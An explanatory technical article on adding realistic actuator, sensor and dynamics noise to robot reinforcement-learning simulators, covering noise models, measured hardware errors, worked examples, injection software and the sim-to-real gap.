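# Realistic Actuator, Sensor and Dynamics Noise in Simulated Reinforcement-Learning Environments

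## What noise in a simulated environment is, and how it relates to the sim-to-real gap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns its observations into actions, to collect more reward. Robots do most of this learning in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move, because simulated trials run faster than real ones and cannot break the robot. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe a four-legged robot whose policy learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, using thousands of simulated copies, and then worked on the real robot.

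In a typical simulator, unlike in the real world, motors carry out commands exactly, sensors report the true state, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, note that most research still relies on such deterministic simulators. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, attribute this to simplicity and reproducibility. Noise injection means deliberately disturbing a simulator's actions, transitions or observations, mostly to prepare a policy for a less exact machine.

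Engineers often have to add the noise themselves. The widely used physics engine MuJoCo (2024) removed its built-in sensor noise in April 2024 because users could not seed the random generator, its developers thought noise was the user's responsibility, and they knew of nobody using the feature. Since February 2026, however, MuJoCo (2026) has let users simulate timing errors by adding arbitrary delays to actuators and sensors.

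### One joint as a decision process

Consider the elbow of a robot arm that swings in the horizontal plane and has to hold an angle of 40 degrees. Fifty times a second a sensor measures the joint's angle and speed (the observation), the policy chooses a torque (the action), the motor applies it, and the forearm moves to a new angle and speed (the transition). The reward could be minus the squared distance from 40 degrees. A very simple simulator needs two equations for the transition:

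$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + \frac{\Delta t}{I}\,(\tau_t - b\,\omega_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + \Delta t\,\omega_{t+1}$$

Here $q$ is the angle, $\omega$ the speed, $\tau$ the torque, $I$ the inertia of the forearm, $b$ the friction in the joint and $\Delta t$ the time step of 0.02 seconds.

The usual mathematical description of such a loop is a Markov decision process, a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For the elbow, the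 state is the pair $(q, \omega)$, and $P$ assigns probability 1 to the next state given by the equations.

A partially observable Markov decision process adds a set of possible observations $\mathcal{Z}$ and an observation model $O(z \mid s)$, the probability of reading $z$ when the true state is $s$. The agent sees only $z$. Earlier readings become useful because together they narrow down where the joint really is. In the full theory, the agent maintains a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, and acts on it. Robot policies commonly use a compact summary of the raw readings instead.

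### Where noise enters

Noise can enter this loop at the executed action, at the transition or at the observation, and the mathematical consequences differ.

Suppose the policy commands a torque $a$ and the motor delivers $\tilde{a}$, drawn from a distribution $\rho(\tilde{a} \mid a)$. As Bordne and Biedenkapp set out, this noise folds into a new transition function:

$$P'(s' \mid s, a) = \int_{\mathcal{A}} P(s' \mid s, \tilde{a})\, \rho(\tilde{a} \mid a)\, d\tilde{a}$$

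The agent still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, but the outcomes of its actions are less predictable. This argument assumes that the error depends only on the current command, which is not true when there is latency. If the torque acting now comes from a command sent two steps ago, the pair $(q, \omega)$ is no longer enough to predict what happens next, even probabilistically, and the state must also include the commands that have been sent but not yet applied.

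Observation noise degrades the policy's information about the arm's motion without directly changing the motion itself. When the policy receives $q + \varepsilon$ instead of $q$, the problem becomes partially observable, and some loss of performance may be unavoidable.

Dynamics noise affects the state transition without passing through the motor. For example, somebody might bump the forearm, or the friction $b$ might rise as the grease cools. Glossop and colleagues simulated taps to the top of a pole and wind against a drone.

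*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, combines all of these in one loop. The environment produces a state, and one module disturbs it before the policy receives it. A second module disturbs the action the policy chooses. The environment, whose own parameters may have shifted, then computes the next state. The benchmark can also disturb the reward, which affects only learning because a trained policy does not use the reward to choose actions.

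The effect of a given noise level depends on where the noise enters the simulation. If the forearm has an inertia of 0.1 kg·m², a torque error of 0.1 N·m changes its speed by 0.02 radians per second in one step. Doubling the inertia halves that change. An error in the angle reading, however, reaches the policy in full. For this reason, Bordne and Biedenkapp warn against directly comparing noise levels on actions and observations.

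### Noise per step and variation per episode

Reinforcement learning in simulation usually runs in episodes, separate attempts that each begin with a reset. A simulator can draw a new random number at every time step, or draw one at the reset and keep it until the episode ends. Errors drawn independently at every step are white noise. Quantities drawn once per episode are usually physical parameters such as $I$ and $b$, or a sensor's zero point.

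Drawing parameters per episode is the core of domain randomisation, the practice of training one policy across many variants of a simulator. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, define it as the search for policy parameters $\theta^*$ that do best on average over the variants:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[ J_{\xi}(\theta) \right]$$

The vector $\xi$ holds the simulator's parameters, $p(\xi)$ is the distribution the engineer chose for them, and $J_{\xi}(\theta)$ is the expected return in the variant with parameters $\xi$. The engineer hopes that the real machine resembles some variant within the range. Many authors use the term "domain randomisation" more loosely than this definition, to also include per-step noise on actions and observations.

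If friction stays fixed for a whole episode, a policy with memory can learn to infer it from how the joint responds in the first second and adapt. It cannot do the same with white noise, because each error carries no information about the next.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, gives a further reason for varying the simulator between episodes. He found that artificially evolved robot controllers could come to depend on the noise itself if its strength was the same in every trial. He therefore redrew the simulator's features, including the noise level, from trial to trial. He regarded ordinary sensor and motor noise within a trial as part of the world to be modelled.

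Per-step noise is much easier to set up than full domain randomisation. For domain randomisation, Valassakis and colleagues had to randomise 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task. When they fixed the parameters and applied small random forces to the simulated bodies at every step, they had 7 to 13 ranges to choose. These forces don't imitate any particular physical error. When little time was allowed for tuning, policies trained with them transferred to a real robot arm at least as well as policies trained with full domain randomisation.

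### Random and systematic error

If the elbow's angle readings scatter around the true angle with a standard deviation of one degree and the errors are independent, the average of 100 readings has a typical error of a tenth of a degree. But if a technician mounted the sensor one degree off, averaging doesn't remove that error, and the joint comes to rest at 39 or 41 degrees when the sensor reads 40. Torque errors accumulate in a similar way. Over 100 steps, independent errors partly cancel and typically add up to about ten times a single error, whereas a constant error adds up to 100 times its size.

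White noise with a mean of zero cannot reproduce this kind of bias, because raising its level widens the scatter of the readings but leaves their average correct. To simulate a wrongly mounted sensor, the engineer draws an offset at the start of each episode and holds it. The error is then constant within each episode, even if the offsets average zero over thousands of episodes. The robot simulator Gazebo therefore has separate settings for the spread of the noise and the spread of the bias, plus a correlation time for biases that drift.

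Glossop and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart has to keep a hinged pole upright. They trained policies without disturbances, then tested them under white noise or a constant offset that began two steps into the episode. The offsets did far more damage, often at low magnitudes, but the harm also depended on the policy. Policies trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, kept an almost ideal score while a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons pushed the cart.

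Some systematic errors are faults in the simulator's equations, and even an offset drawn per episode may not capture them. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot project in which randomising the dynamics was not enough. The engineers first had to improve the actuator model, then randomised what remained uncertain.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

"Sim-to-real gap" is the common name for two quantities that Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, keep apart. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the real world as models, whatever policy runs in them. Its main components are a dynamics gap and a perception gap:

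$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{M}_{\text{real}}}\left[ D\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{S}_{\text{real}}}\left[ D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right]$$

$D$ can be any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the averages run over situations that occur in the real system. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy $\pi$. It is the absolute difference between the expected return $J$ of that policy in simulation and in reality:

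$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

Adding noise to the simulated elbow sensor can narrow the perception gap. Suppose the real readings have a bias of 0.3 degrees and a Gaussian scatter of 0.1 degrees, and let $D$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard choice that is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Without simulated noise, the gap is infinite. With unbiased Gaussian noise, the gap is smallest when the simulated scatter is also 0.1 degrees, where it equals $0.3^2 / (2 \times 0.1^2) = 4.5$. To close the remaining gap, the simulator must also reproduce the 0.3-degree bias.

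However, the divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. When the real distribution comes first, the unbiased noise that minimizes the divergence has a scatter of about 0.32 degrees, three times the true value, because noise that wide covers the biased readings. Which noise is most realistic therefore depends on how realism is measured.

Aljalbout and colleagues hold that the reality gap cannot be eliminated in practice and need not be for transfer to succeed. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same reality gap can cause very different losses of performance. It compares two policies trained in the same simulator, without randomisation, for the same cat-sized robot with springs in its legs. A neural network trained with soft actor-critic, a leading algorithm, ran at 0.81 metres per second in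 simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot. A set of simple oscillators that moved the joints rhythmically reached 0.55 metres per second in simulation and 0.36 in reality. The simulator left out the dynamics of the motors, an omission that affected the network's rapid, jerky commands much more than the oscillators' smooth ones. The oscillators also used no sensors, so errors in the sensor model could not affect them.

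Jakobi explained in 1997 that a controller transfers from an inaccurate simulator to reality if it relies only on features that the simulator models well and tolerates the remaining errors in those features. Feedback helps a controller tolerate these errors. For example, a policy that keeps correcting the elbow's angle will reach 40 degrees even if the simulated friction was 20 per cent too low.

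A small performance gap does not prove that a policy is good, though. A policy that never moves the elbow scores equally badly in simulation and in reality, so its gap is near zero. Jakobi's test avoids this problem because its only criterion is whether the robot reliably does the task in reality.

### Why noise-free simulators reward exact repetition

In a deterministic simulator, a fixed list of torques that once brought the elbow to 40 degrees will do so every time. Training therefore doesn't favour a policy that responds to the angle over one that has in effect memorised the list. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) measured how well memorising can work in a collection of Atari video games with no randomness. Their test algorithm, the Brute, stores the histories of play it has visited in a tree and follows the best one found so far,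 with an occasional random deviation. Because identical actions have identical outcomes, the Brute needs only one visit to a branch to determine its value.

The Brute averaged 6,909 points on the game Asterix, while DQN, a learning algorithm based on a neural network, averaged 3,501. Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", where the game has a 25 per cent chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN still reached 3,123. Randomising only the starting position is less effective, because everything after the start stays deterministic and methods like the Brute still do well.

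Some algorithms use the repetition on purpose. *Go-Explore* (2019) returns to a promising situation by replaying the stored actions that first led there. In robotics, controllers more often come to depend on the repetition without anyone noticing. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey found a controller for a small wheeled robot that relied on turning through exactly ninety degrees. The oscillators of Raffin and colleagues also ignored their sensors, but they still made the real robot walk because their rhythm does not require the robot to be in an exact state at an exact moment.

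Even crude noise removes the reward for exact repetition, but it is harder to say whether noise also prepares a policy for a particular machine. It is unclear how realistic the noise has to be. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies trained on simple Gaussian noise may fail under real sensor errors, which depend on the state and persist over time, yet the random forces used by Valassakis and colleagues helped despite being very unrealistic. Noise can also impair learning badly, as mild observation noise during training did on the two harder of three tasks in Bordne and Biedenkapp's simulations. Nor is it clear how much of the sim-to-real gap noise can close, since the gap also includes falling battery voltage, hidden filters in the motor electronics and limbs that bend under load.

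## Measured noise in real machines and the models that imitate it

Engineers know some of a robot's errors in detail because they can test its parts on a bench. They can have a motor swing a known weight, leave an inertial sensor still for hours, or point a depth camera at a flat wall. These tests show that real errors are often delayed, one-sided or dependent on what the robot is doing, so independent random numbers only partly imitate them.

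### Motors and gears

An ideal simulated motor delivers the commanded torque at once. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) lists the terms that govern a real joint motor. In a standard form, they give this equation of motion:

$$J\,\ddot{\theta} = K_\tau\,(i + i_d) - d\,\dot{\theta} - \tau_f(\dot{\theta}) + \tau_{\text{ext}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the joint angle, $J$ the inertia of the rotor and gears, $i$ the commanded current and $K_\tau$ the torque per ampere. The disturbance current $i_d$ covers effects such as cogging, a ripple in the torque as the rotor's magnets pass the teeth of the motor's core. Viscous friction $d\,\dot{\theta}$ grows with speed. The term $\tau_f$ contains Coulomb friction, which opposes motion with a constant torque, and stiction, which the motor must overcome before the joint moves. The load is $\tau_{\text{ext}}$.

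Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, measured the small servo motors that drive the 16 joints of their robot hand. They fixed a weighted arm to a single servo, recorded 240 movements of about six seconds each, and fitted a friction model from the same family as those in *Extended Friction Models for the Physics Simulation of Servo Actuators* (2024). The fitted model has a constant friction of 0.0049 N·m and another term that rises with the motor's own torque, with a coefficient of 0.42. Friction is therefore much higher when a finger presses on an object than when it moves freely.

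To find the delays, they sent an oscillation of rising frequency to all 16 joints, replayed the same commands in a simulation without delays, and shifted the two recordings in time until they matched. A command took 17.5 milliseconds to show up in the joint readings. Each reading was 4.9 milliseconds old when the computer used it, which leaves 12.6 milliseconds for the motor. The wrist camera lagged by 62.4 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between the policy's decisions. Adding these delays to the simulation reduced the root-mean-square error between the simulated and real joints from 1.14 to 0.45 degrees, which removed about 84 per cent of the mean squared error.

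Motors also saturate, so beyond some point a larger command has no further effect. Chuang and colleagues capped the voltage of most joints at about 23 per cent of the supply. With their fitted gains, a joint reaches this cap when it is about four degrees from its target. The supply voltage also varies. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that a battery's voltage drops under load, by an amount that depends on its temperature and age, and that this reduces the available torque. In the robot hand, all the servos share one 5-volt power line. If the line has a resistance of 0.4 ohms, the highest value that Chuang and colleagues simulated, a combined current of 2 amperes lowers the voltage by 0.8 volts, or 16 per cent of the supply.

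Very small commands may not move the motor. Motor drivers can only output voltage in discrete steps, which creates a dead zone around zero, and stiction widens it. Gears add backlash, the free play between their teeth, so when the motor reverses, it turns a little before the limb follows. *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) compared simulations with and without backlash, and the simulated front feet lifted higher than the real ones when backlash was left out. These effects are worst in motors with high gear ratios. *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025) notes that simple domain randomisation has worked well for robots with few or no gears, because a basic formula describes their motors accurately.

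*Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a walking policy trained with conventional domain randomisation. On the real robot, it could only walk backward and fell when walking forward. After training with a motor model learned from recordings, it walked forward normally.

Much of this motor error is repeatable, since at a given temperature and voltage the same command in the same state meets nearly the same friction every time. White noise on the torque is a poor imitation because it helps the motion as often as it hinders it, whereas friction always opposes the motion.

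### Joint and inertial sensors

A joint encoder measures an angle in discrete steps, from a zero point that somebody had to set. Chuang and colleagues allowed for zero errors of up to 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees. An inertial measurement unit, which combines gyroscopes for turning speed with accelerometers, has a less stable error. The usual model for a gyroscope, which *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (2026) presents, adds two errors to the true turning speed $\omega$:

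$$\omega_m = \omega + b + n, \qquad \dot{b} = n_b$$

The measurement noise $n$ is white. The bias $b$ follows a random walk, changing by a small random amount $n_b$ at each moment, with no tendency to return to zero.

To separate the two errors, engineers leave the sensor motionless and compute the Allan variance, which David Allan of the US National Bureau of Standards proposed in the 1960s. They cut the recording into blocks of duration $T$, average each block, and compare neighbouring averages $\bar{y}_k$ and $\bar{y}_{k+1}$:

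$$\sigma^2(T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\langle (\bar{y}_{k+1} - \bar{y}_k)^2 \right\rangle$$

Over short blocks, white noise dominates and the square root of this quantity falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. As the blocks get longer, the curve flattens. The height of the flat stretch gives the bias instability, as *The Setting of IMU Parameters in Kalman Filtering-based Information Fusion* (2026) explains. Over still longer blocks, the random walk makes the curve rise again.

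*A Fast and Robust Camera-IMU Online Calibration Method For Localization System* (2023) reports average white noise of 0.0018 radians per second (about 0.1 degrees per second) for the gyroscopes of one unit and 0.020 metres per second squared (about 0.2 per cent of gravity) for its accelerometers. These errors are small, but if a robot tracks its heading by adding up gyroscope readings, a constant bias of 0.1 degrees per second would put the heading wrong by six degrees after one minute.

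*Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026) uses the Allan test to compare more than nine hours of data from a real inertial sensor with the output of Stonefish, a simulator for underwater robots. Stonefish's original gyroscope model produced almost pure white noise of about 0.0016 radians per second. A new model, with white noise of about 0.0005 radians per second and a drifting bias, closely followed the real sensor's Allan curve.

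### Depth cameras and lidar

Cai, Plozza and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Analysis and Modeling of the PMD Flexx2 Depth Camera*, studied a 13-gram camera that measures distance with reflected infrared light. They pointed it at a flat white surface from various distances and angles and took 300 images at each setting. The errors along the line of sight were close to Gaussian, with a standard deviation in metres of

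$$\sigma_z(z, \theta) = a + bz + cz^2 + d\,z^{2.7}\,\frac{\theta^2}{(\pi/2 - \theta)^2}$$

where $z$ is the distance in metres and $\theta$ the angle of incidence, which is zero when the camera faces the surface directly. In the least noisy of the three modes they tested, the coefficients were $a = 0.002362$, $b = -0.001041$, $c = 0.000753$ and $d = 0.000185$. At one metre and 15 degrees, the formula gives an error of 2.1 millimetres. At two metres and 60 degrees, it gives 8.1 millimetres.

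The camera misplaced the edge of the surface by about a pixel, and these errors were not Gaussian. Cai and colleagues modeled them with a deliberately wide Gaussian anyway, at 0.9 to 1.6 pixels depending on the mode. Black and metallic materials left more pixels without a valid reading, which made their noise particularly hard to model.

Distance affects noise differently in different types of camera. A stereo camera calculates distance from how far a point shifts between two images. Distant points shift less, so a one-pixel error changes the distance estimate more. *Influence of Depth Camera Noise Models on Respiration Estimation* (2024) explains that the distance error grows with the square of the distance, and *Graph-Based Depth Denoising & Dequantization for Point Cloud Enhancement* (2021) confirmed this for a stereo camera, the Intel RealSense D435, between 0.6 and 1.5 metres. In *Enhancement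 of 3D Camera Synthetic Training Data with Noise Models* (2024), noise rose clearly with distance in two cameras that project patterns of light, but much less in the Kinect v2, which measures the travel time of light.

Lidar scans its surroundings with laser beams, and lidar readings also depend on what the beams hit. Aljalbout and colleagues write that simulators have difficulty reproducing the effects of the material's reflectivity, the angle of incidence and the spreading of the beam.

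### Contact and terrain

When a robot's foot or finger touches something, the materials deform, friction changes with sliding speed, and the contact can alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators replace this with point contacts and simple friction laws to save computing time. Outdoors, the ground also changes from step to step. The robot changes too, over weeks from wear and over minutes from temperature.

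Friction is hard to measure precisely and can change over time, so engineers often choose a wide range for it. Chuang and colleagues eventually varied the fingertips' sliding friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.2, a factor of four, but varied the measured motor parameters by only 10 per cent either way.

### The standard noise models

Simulators build most of their noise from a few simple models. In the table below, $x_t$ is the clean command or measurement at step $t$, and $y_t$ is its value after the disturbance. Each $\varepsilon_t$ is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

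| Model | Formula | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| White Gaussian noise | $y_t = x_t + \sigma\varepsilon_t$ | Electronic noise in a sensor |
| Per-episode bias | $y_t = x_t + b$, with $b$ drawn at the reset | Wrongly zeroed joint sensor |
| First-order autoregressive noise | $y_t = x_t + n_t$, with $n_t = \rho\,n_{t-1} + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon_t$ | Sensor drift, gusts of wind |
| Random delay | $y_t = x_{t-d}$, with $d$ drawn from $0, 1, \dots, D$ | Latency of motors, cameras and data links |
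| Quantisation | $y_t = \Delta \cdot \text{round}(x_t/\Delta)$ | Encoder counts, voltage steps |
| Dropout | $y_t = x_t$ with probability $1-p$, otherwise $y_t = y_{t-1}$ | Lost messages |
| Strength scaling | $y_t = k\,x_t$, with $k$ drawn at the reset | Weak motor, low supply voltage |

In autoregressive noise, each error is a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one plus a new random term. Errors $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$. Scaling the new term by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ keeps the overall standard deviation at $\sigma$, so an engineer can change how long errors last without changing their size. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives white noise, and as $\rho$ approaches 1 the error behaves more and more like a bias.

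Quantisation can act like noise or like a bias. An encoder with 4,096 counts per turn has steps of 0.088 degrees and a typical rounding error of 0.025 degrees. This error changes from reading to reading while the joint moves but stays the same once the joint stops, and averaging then cannot remove it unless some other noise is present.

If the simulator redraws the random delay $d$ at every step, an old command can take effect after a newer one, which cannot happen on some real data links. The engineer can avoid this by holding $d$ fixed for an episode or by discarding any command that arrives out of order.

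Strength scaling has no effect on a zero command and the most effect on a large one, as in a real motor that is weaker than specified. To simulate dropout, Chuang and colleagues gave each command a 3 per cent chance of being lost, in which case the previous command stayed in force for up to 0.2 seconds. In a depth image, a missing pixel usually becomes zero rather than keeping its previous value.

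### Averaging 25 readings under three kinds of noise

Suppose a position sensor has an error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 millimetres, and the agent averages $n = 25$ readings of an object that does not move. If errors $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho^k$, the variance of the error in the average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)\rho^k\right]$$

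With white noise, $\rho$ is 0 and the sum vanishes. The remaining error is $10/\sqrt{25} = 2$ millimetres.

With autoregressive noise and $\rho = 0.78$, the sum is 2.90 and the bracket is 6.80. The remaining error is $\sqrt{(100/25) \times 6.80} \approx 5.2$ millimetres, so the 25 readings reduce the error less than four independent ones would. The agent would need about 200 readings to reduce the error to 2 millimetres.

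A fixed bias corresponds to $\rho = 1$. The sum is then 12 and the bracket is 25, so the error after averaging is $\sqrt{(100/25) \times 25} = 10$ millimetres, the same as for a single reading.

As a real sensor's output is averaged for longer, its main source of error can shift from noise to drifting bias. In *Towards Learning-Based Gyrocompassing* (2023), averaging the output of a motionless gyroscope reduced its error for about 250 seconds, after which this drift prevented further improvement. *Parametric and State Estimation of Stationary MEMS-IMUs* (2023) accordingly uses averaging for the noise and calibration for the bias.

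A policy learns different behaviour under each kind of noise. Under white noise, a policy with memory does well to average many readings. If the real errors are correlated, the same policy reacts late because it is still averaging old readings, and its estimate is 2.6 times less accurate than in training. Under autoregressive noise, a policy does better with less smoothing and a larger safety margin. Under a bias that changes from episode to episode, the policy must either tolerate the offset, for example by opening a gripper wider than the object requires, or infer it from another sensor or from touch.

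The order is reversed for speed, which a controller can estimate from the difference between two successive readings. White noise gives this difference an error of $10\sqrt{2} \approx 14.1$ millimetres, and the autoregressive noise gives it an error of $10\sqrt{2(1-0.78)} \approx 6.6$ millimetres. A fixed bias gives it no error, because the errors in the two readings cancel. An engineer who uses white noise to imitate a biased sensor therefore makes position too easy to estimate and speed too hard.

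### One control step through an injection pipeline

The following example, with illustrative numbers, combines the models on the elbow joint from the previous section, with the same inertia of 0.1 kg·m² and time step of 0.02 seconds. At reset, the simulator draws values that hold for the whole episode: a motor strength of 0.94, a friction of 0.06 N·m·s/rad instead of the nominal 0.05, a command delay of one step and a zero error of +0.60 degrees in the angle sensor. Some steps later, the forearm is at 38.00 degrees and is turning towards the 40-degree target at 0.200 radians per second.

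The policy commands a torque of 0.80 N·m. The simulator puts this command in a queue and takes out the previous one, 0.50 N·m. This command has a 3 per cent chance of being lost, but this time it arrives. The motor strength reduces it to 0.470 N·m. White noise of −0.012 N·m then brings it to 0.458 N·m, which is below the motor's limit of 2 N·m, so saturation doesn't change it.

A slowly varying push on the forearm provides the dynamics noise. At the previous step, this push amounted to 0.030 N·m. With $\rho = 0.9$, 0.027 of that remains, and a fresh draw adds 0.004. The total torque is now 0.489 N·m, and the simulator computes the new speed and angle:

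$$\omega = 0.200 + \frac{0.02}{0.1}\,(0.489 - 0.06 \times 0.200) = 0.295 \text{ rad/s}$$

$$q = 38.00^\circ + 0.02 \times 0.295 \times \frac{180^\circ}{\pi} = 38.34^\circ$$

The observation starts from this true angle. The zero error raises it to 38.94 degrees, and white noise of −0.05 degrees lowers it to 38.89. The encoder, which has 4,096 counts per turn, rounds this to count 442, or 38.85 degrees. The simulator estimates speed from the change since the previous reading, count 439. A change of three counts in 0.02 seconds is a speed of 0.230 radians per second.

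So the policy receives an angle of 38.85 degrees and a speed of 0.230 radians per second, while the forearm is at 38.34 degrees and moves at 0.295 radians per second. Without noise and with nominal friction, the policy would have received 38.41 degrees and 0.358 radians per second. The delay causes most of the change in the motion because it replaces the new command with one 0.30 N·m weaker, while the other torque errors total 0.011 N·m. Most of the error in the angle reading comes from the sensor's zero error.

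A real encoder rounds a signal that already contains noise. If the simulator added the noise after rounding, the policy would receive angles that the encoder can never output.

The simulator still has the true state and can use it to compute the reward. Some engineers also give the true state to a policy during training. Chuang and colleagues first trained a policy on noise-free positions and speeds, then trained a second policy to imitate it from the noisy observations available on the real hand.

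### Software that injects noise

robosuite, a library of simulated robot tasks, builds such a pipeline for sensors. As its documentation page, robosuite's *Sim-to-Real Transfer*, describes, it wraps each noise-free MuJoCo sensor in an object called an Observable. This samples the true value at a rate of its own, passes it through a "corrupter" function that adds the error, then through a filter. Another function sets the delay. Users can replace any of these functions while the simulation runs.

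The separate sampling rate lets a simulated sensor run faster than the policy, as many real ones do. In robosuite's example, the policy acts ten times a second and the sensor samples forty times, so the filter receives four readings for every action. Averaging them would halve the standard deviation of white noise. The corrupter can be any function, including one that stores its last error to produce autoregressive noise.

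US patent 11,845,190, *Injecting noise into robot simulation* (2023), covers a similar idea for robot controllers that run outside the simulator. Software between the controller and the simulator intercepts joint commands to the simulated robot and sensor data from it, and adds noise to either. A chain of interceptors can add several kinds of noise in turn. Because the software adds noise outside the controller, the real controller can run unmodified. Trea's page on the inventor Paul Bechard lists a second patent with the same title, number 12,214,507, which Google received in February 2025.

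The patent distinguishes "stateless" noise, which does not depend on earlier errors, from "stateful" noise, which does. Its first claim concerns stateful noise on joint commands. In one version, a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory from step to step, generates the errors from conditions such as temperature, humidity and dust. The patent illustrates this with a simulated arm that gradually sags, as a real arm might when its battery runs down. It reports no experiment showing that policies trained this way perform better.

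In *Noise is all you need to bridge the sim-to-real locomotion gap* (2026), the robotics company Menlo describes putting the robot's real firmware, the low-level program on its own processor, inside the simulation loop. According to Menlo, MuJoCo generates raw accelerometer and gyroscope values, and an emulator delivers them in the same format as the real sensor's data link. The firmware uses them to estimate the direction of gravity, as it would on the robot, and sends motor commands over a second emulated link. A motor emulator delays each reply by a random 0.4 to 2 milliseconds. The motor's data sheet lists 0.4 milliseconds, but Menlo found that the real response time fluctuates.

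This setup can expose faults that a noise formula would not reproduce because they arise in the program itself. For example, the control loop may finish before a motor's reply arrives, or the firmware may misread messages when the link is busy. Menlo writes that the processor becomes part of the robot's dynamics during training, but it mostly describes automatic tests that run when programmers change the code. The company's evidence consists of videos of its two-legged robot walking and recovering from pushes, and plots of joint angles in simulation and reality. It gives no success rates and no comparison with a policy trained without the firmware.

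### Unintended noise in real-time simulators

Some simulators produce noise even when none is deliberately added. PyBullet, a widely used physics simulator, has a real-time mode that takes the length of each time step from the computer's clock. The operating system divides the processor's time between many jobs, so the steps vary in length and the same commands lead to slightly different movements. *Facilitating Sim-to-real by Intrinsic Stochasticity of Real-Time Simulation in Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enayati, Dershan and colleagues, 2023) measured this variation and used it for training.

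A simulated Kinova arm performed three tasks 50 times each, on a workstation with no other programs active. When the arm reached for a point, processor load had a correlation of 0.44 with variation in joint speed, so it accounted for about a fifth of the differences between runs. Its correlation with variation in torque was about −0.4. The graphics card mattered most when the arm picked up and placed an object, with correlations of up to 0.72, and memory use mattered most when it pushed one.

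Soufi Enayati and colleagues then repeated the reaching movement on the real arm. Joint speeds varied between runs by about 0.63 degrees per second in real-time simulation and by 0.26 to 0.28 on the real robot. Torque varied 19 to 35 times as much in simulation as on the real robot, so the size of the simulated torque noise was not realistic. The simulated and real signals did contain a similar mix of slow and fast fluctuations, which the team takes as a sign of similar dynamics.

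In the training experiment, the arm had to bring its tip within 5 centimetres of a target. A policy trained in real-time mode, with link lengths that varied by up to 1 per cent, succeeded in 94 per cent of 50 trials on the real arm. A policy trained on the manufacturer's exact dimensions without randomisation succeeded in 80 per cent. The other three policies never succeeded. One had trained with the same varying link lengths but regular time steps, another with additional noise on its observations, and the last on slightly wrong dimensions without randomisation.

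The wrong dimensions cast doubt on the apparently strong support these results give for clock noise. The paper gives the error in each of two links as 0.04 per cent, or 0.4 millimetres on a metre of arm, which is too small to explain why the average miss rose from 4 to 15 centimetres. Either the figure is a misprint, or something else, such as luck in training, separated the policies. All 50 trials also had the same starting pose and target, so they mostly show how consistently one policy repeats one movement.

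Clock noise is convenient because nobody has to choose its range. But it depends on the computer, as Soufi Enayati and colleagues acknowledge, and a faster machine may produce a different amount. Users also cannot reproduce it by fixing a random seed, a drawback it shares with MuJoCo's former sensor noise.

### Why fixed Gaussian noise persists

Real sensor noise is often correlated and state-dependent, but Aljalbout and colleagues report that many simulators still use Gaussian noise with a fixed variance. Simulators treat variations in the ground in much the same way, if they include them at all.

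For the depth camera in Cai and colleagues' study, a simulator that used the noise measured at one metre and 15 degrees everywhere would make the noise at two metres and 60 degrees almost four times too small. Using an average over all conditions would make nearby surfaces too noisy and distant, slanted surfaces too clean.

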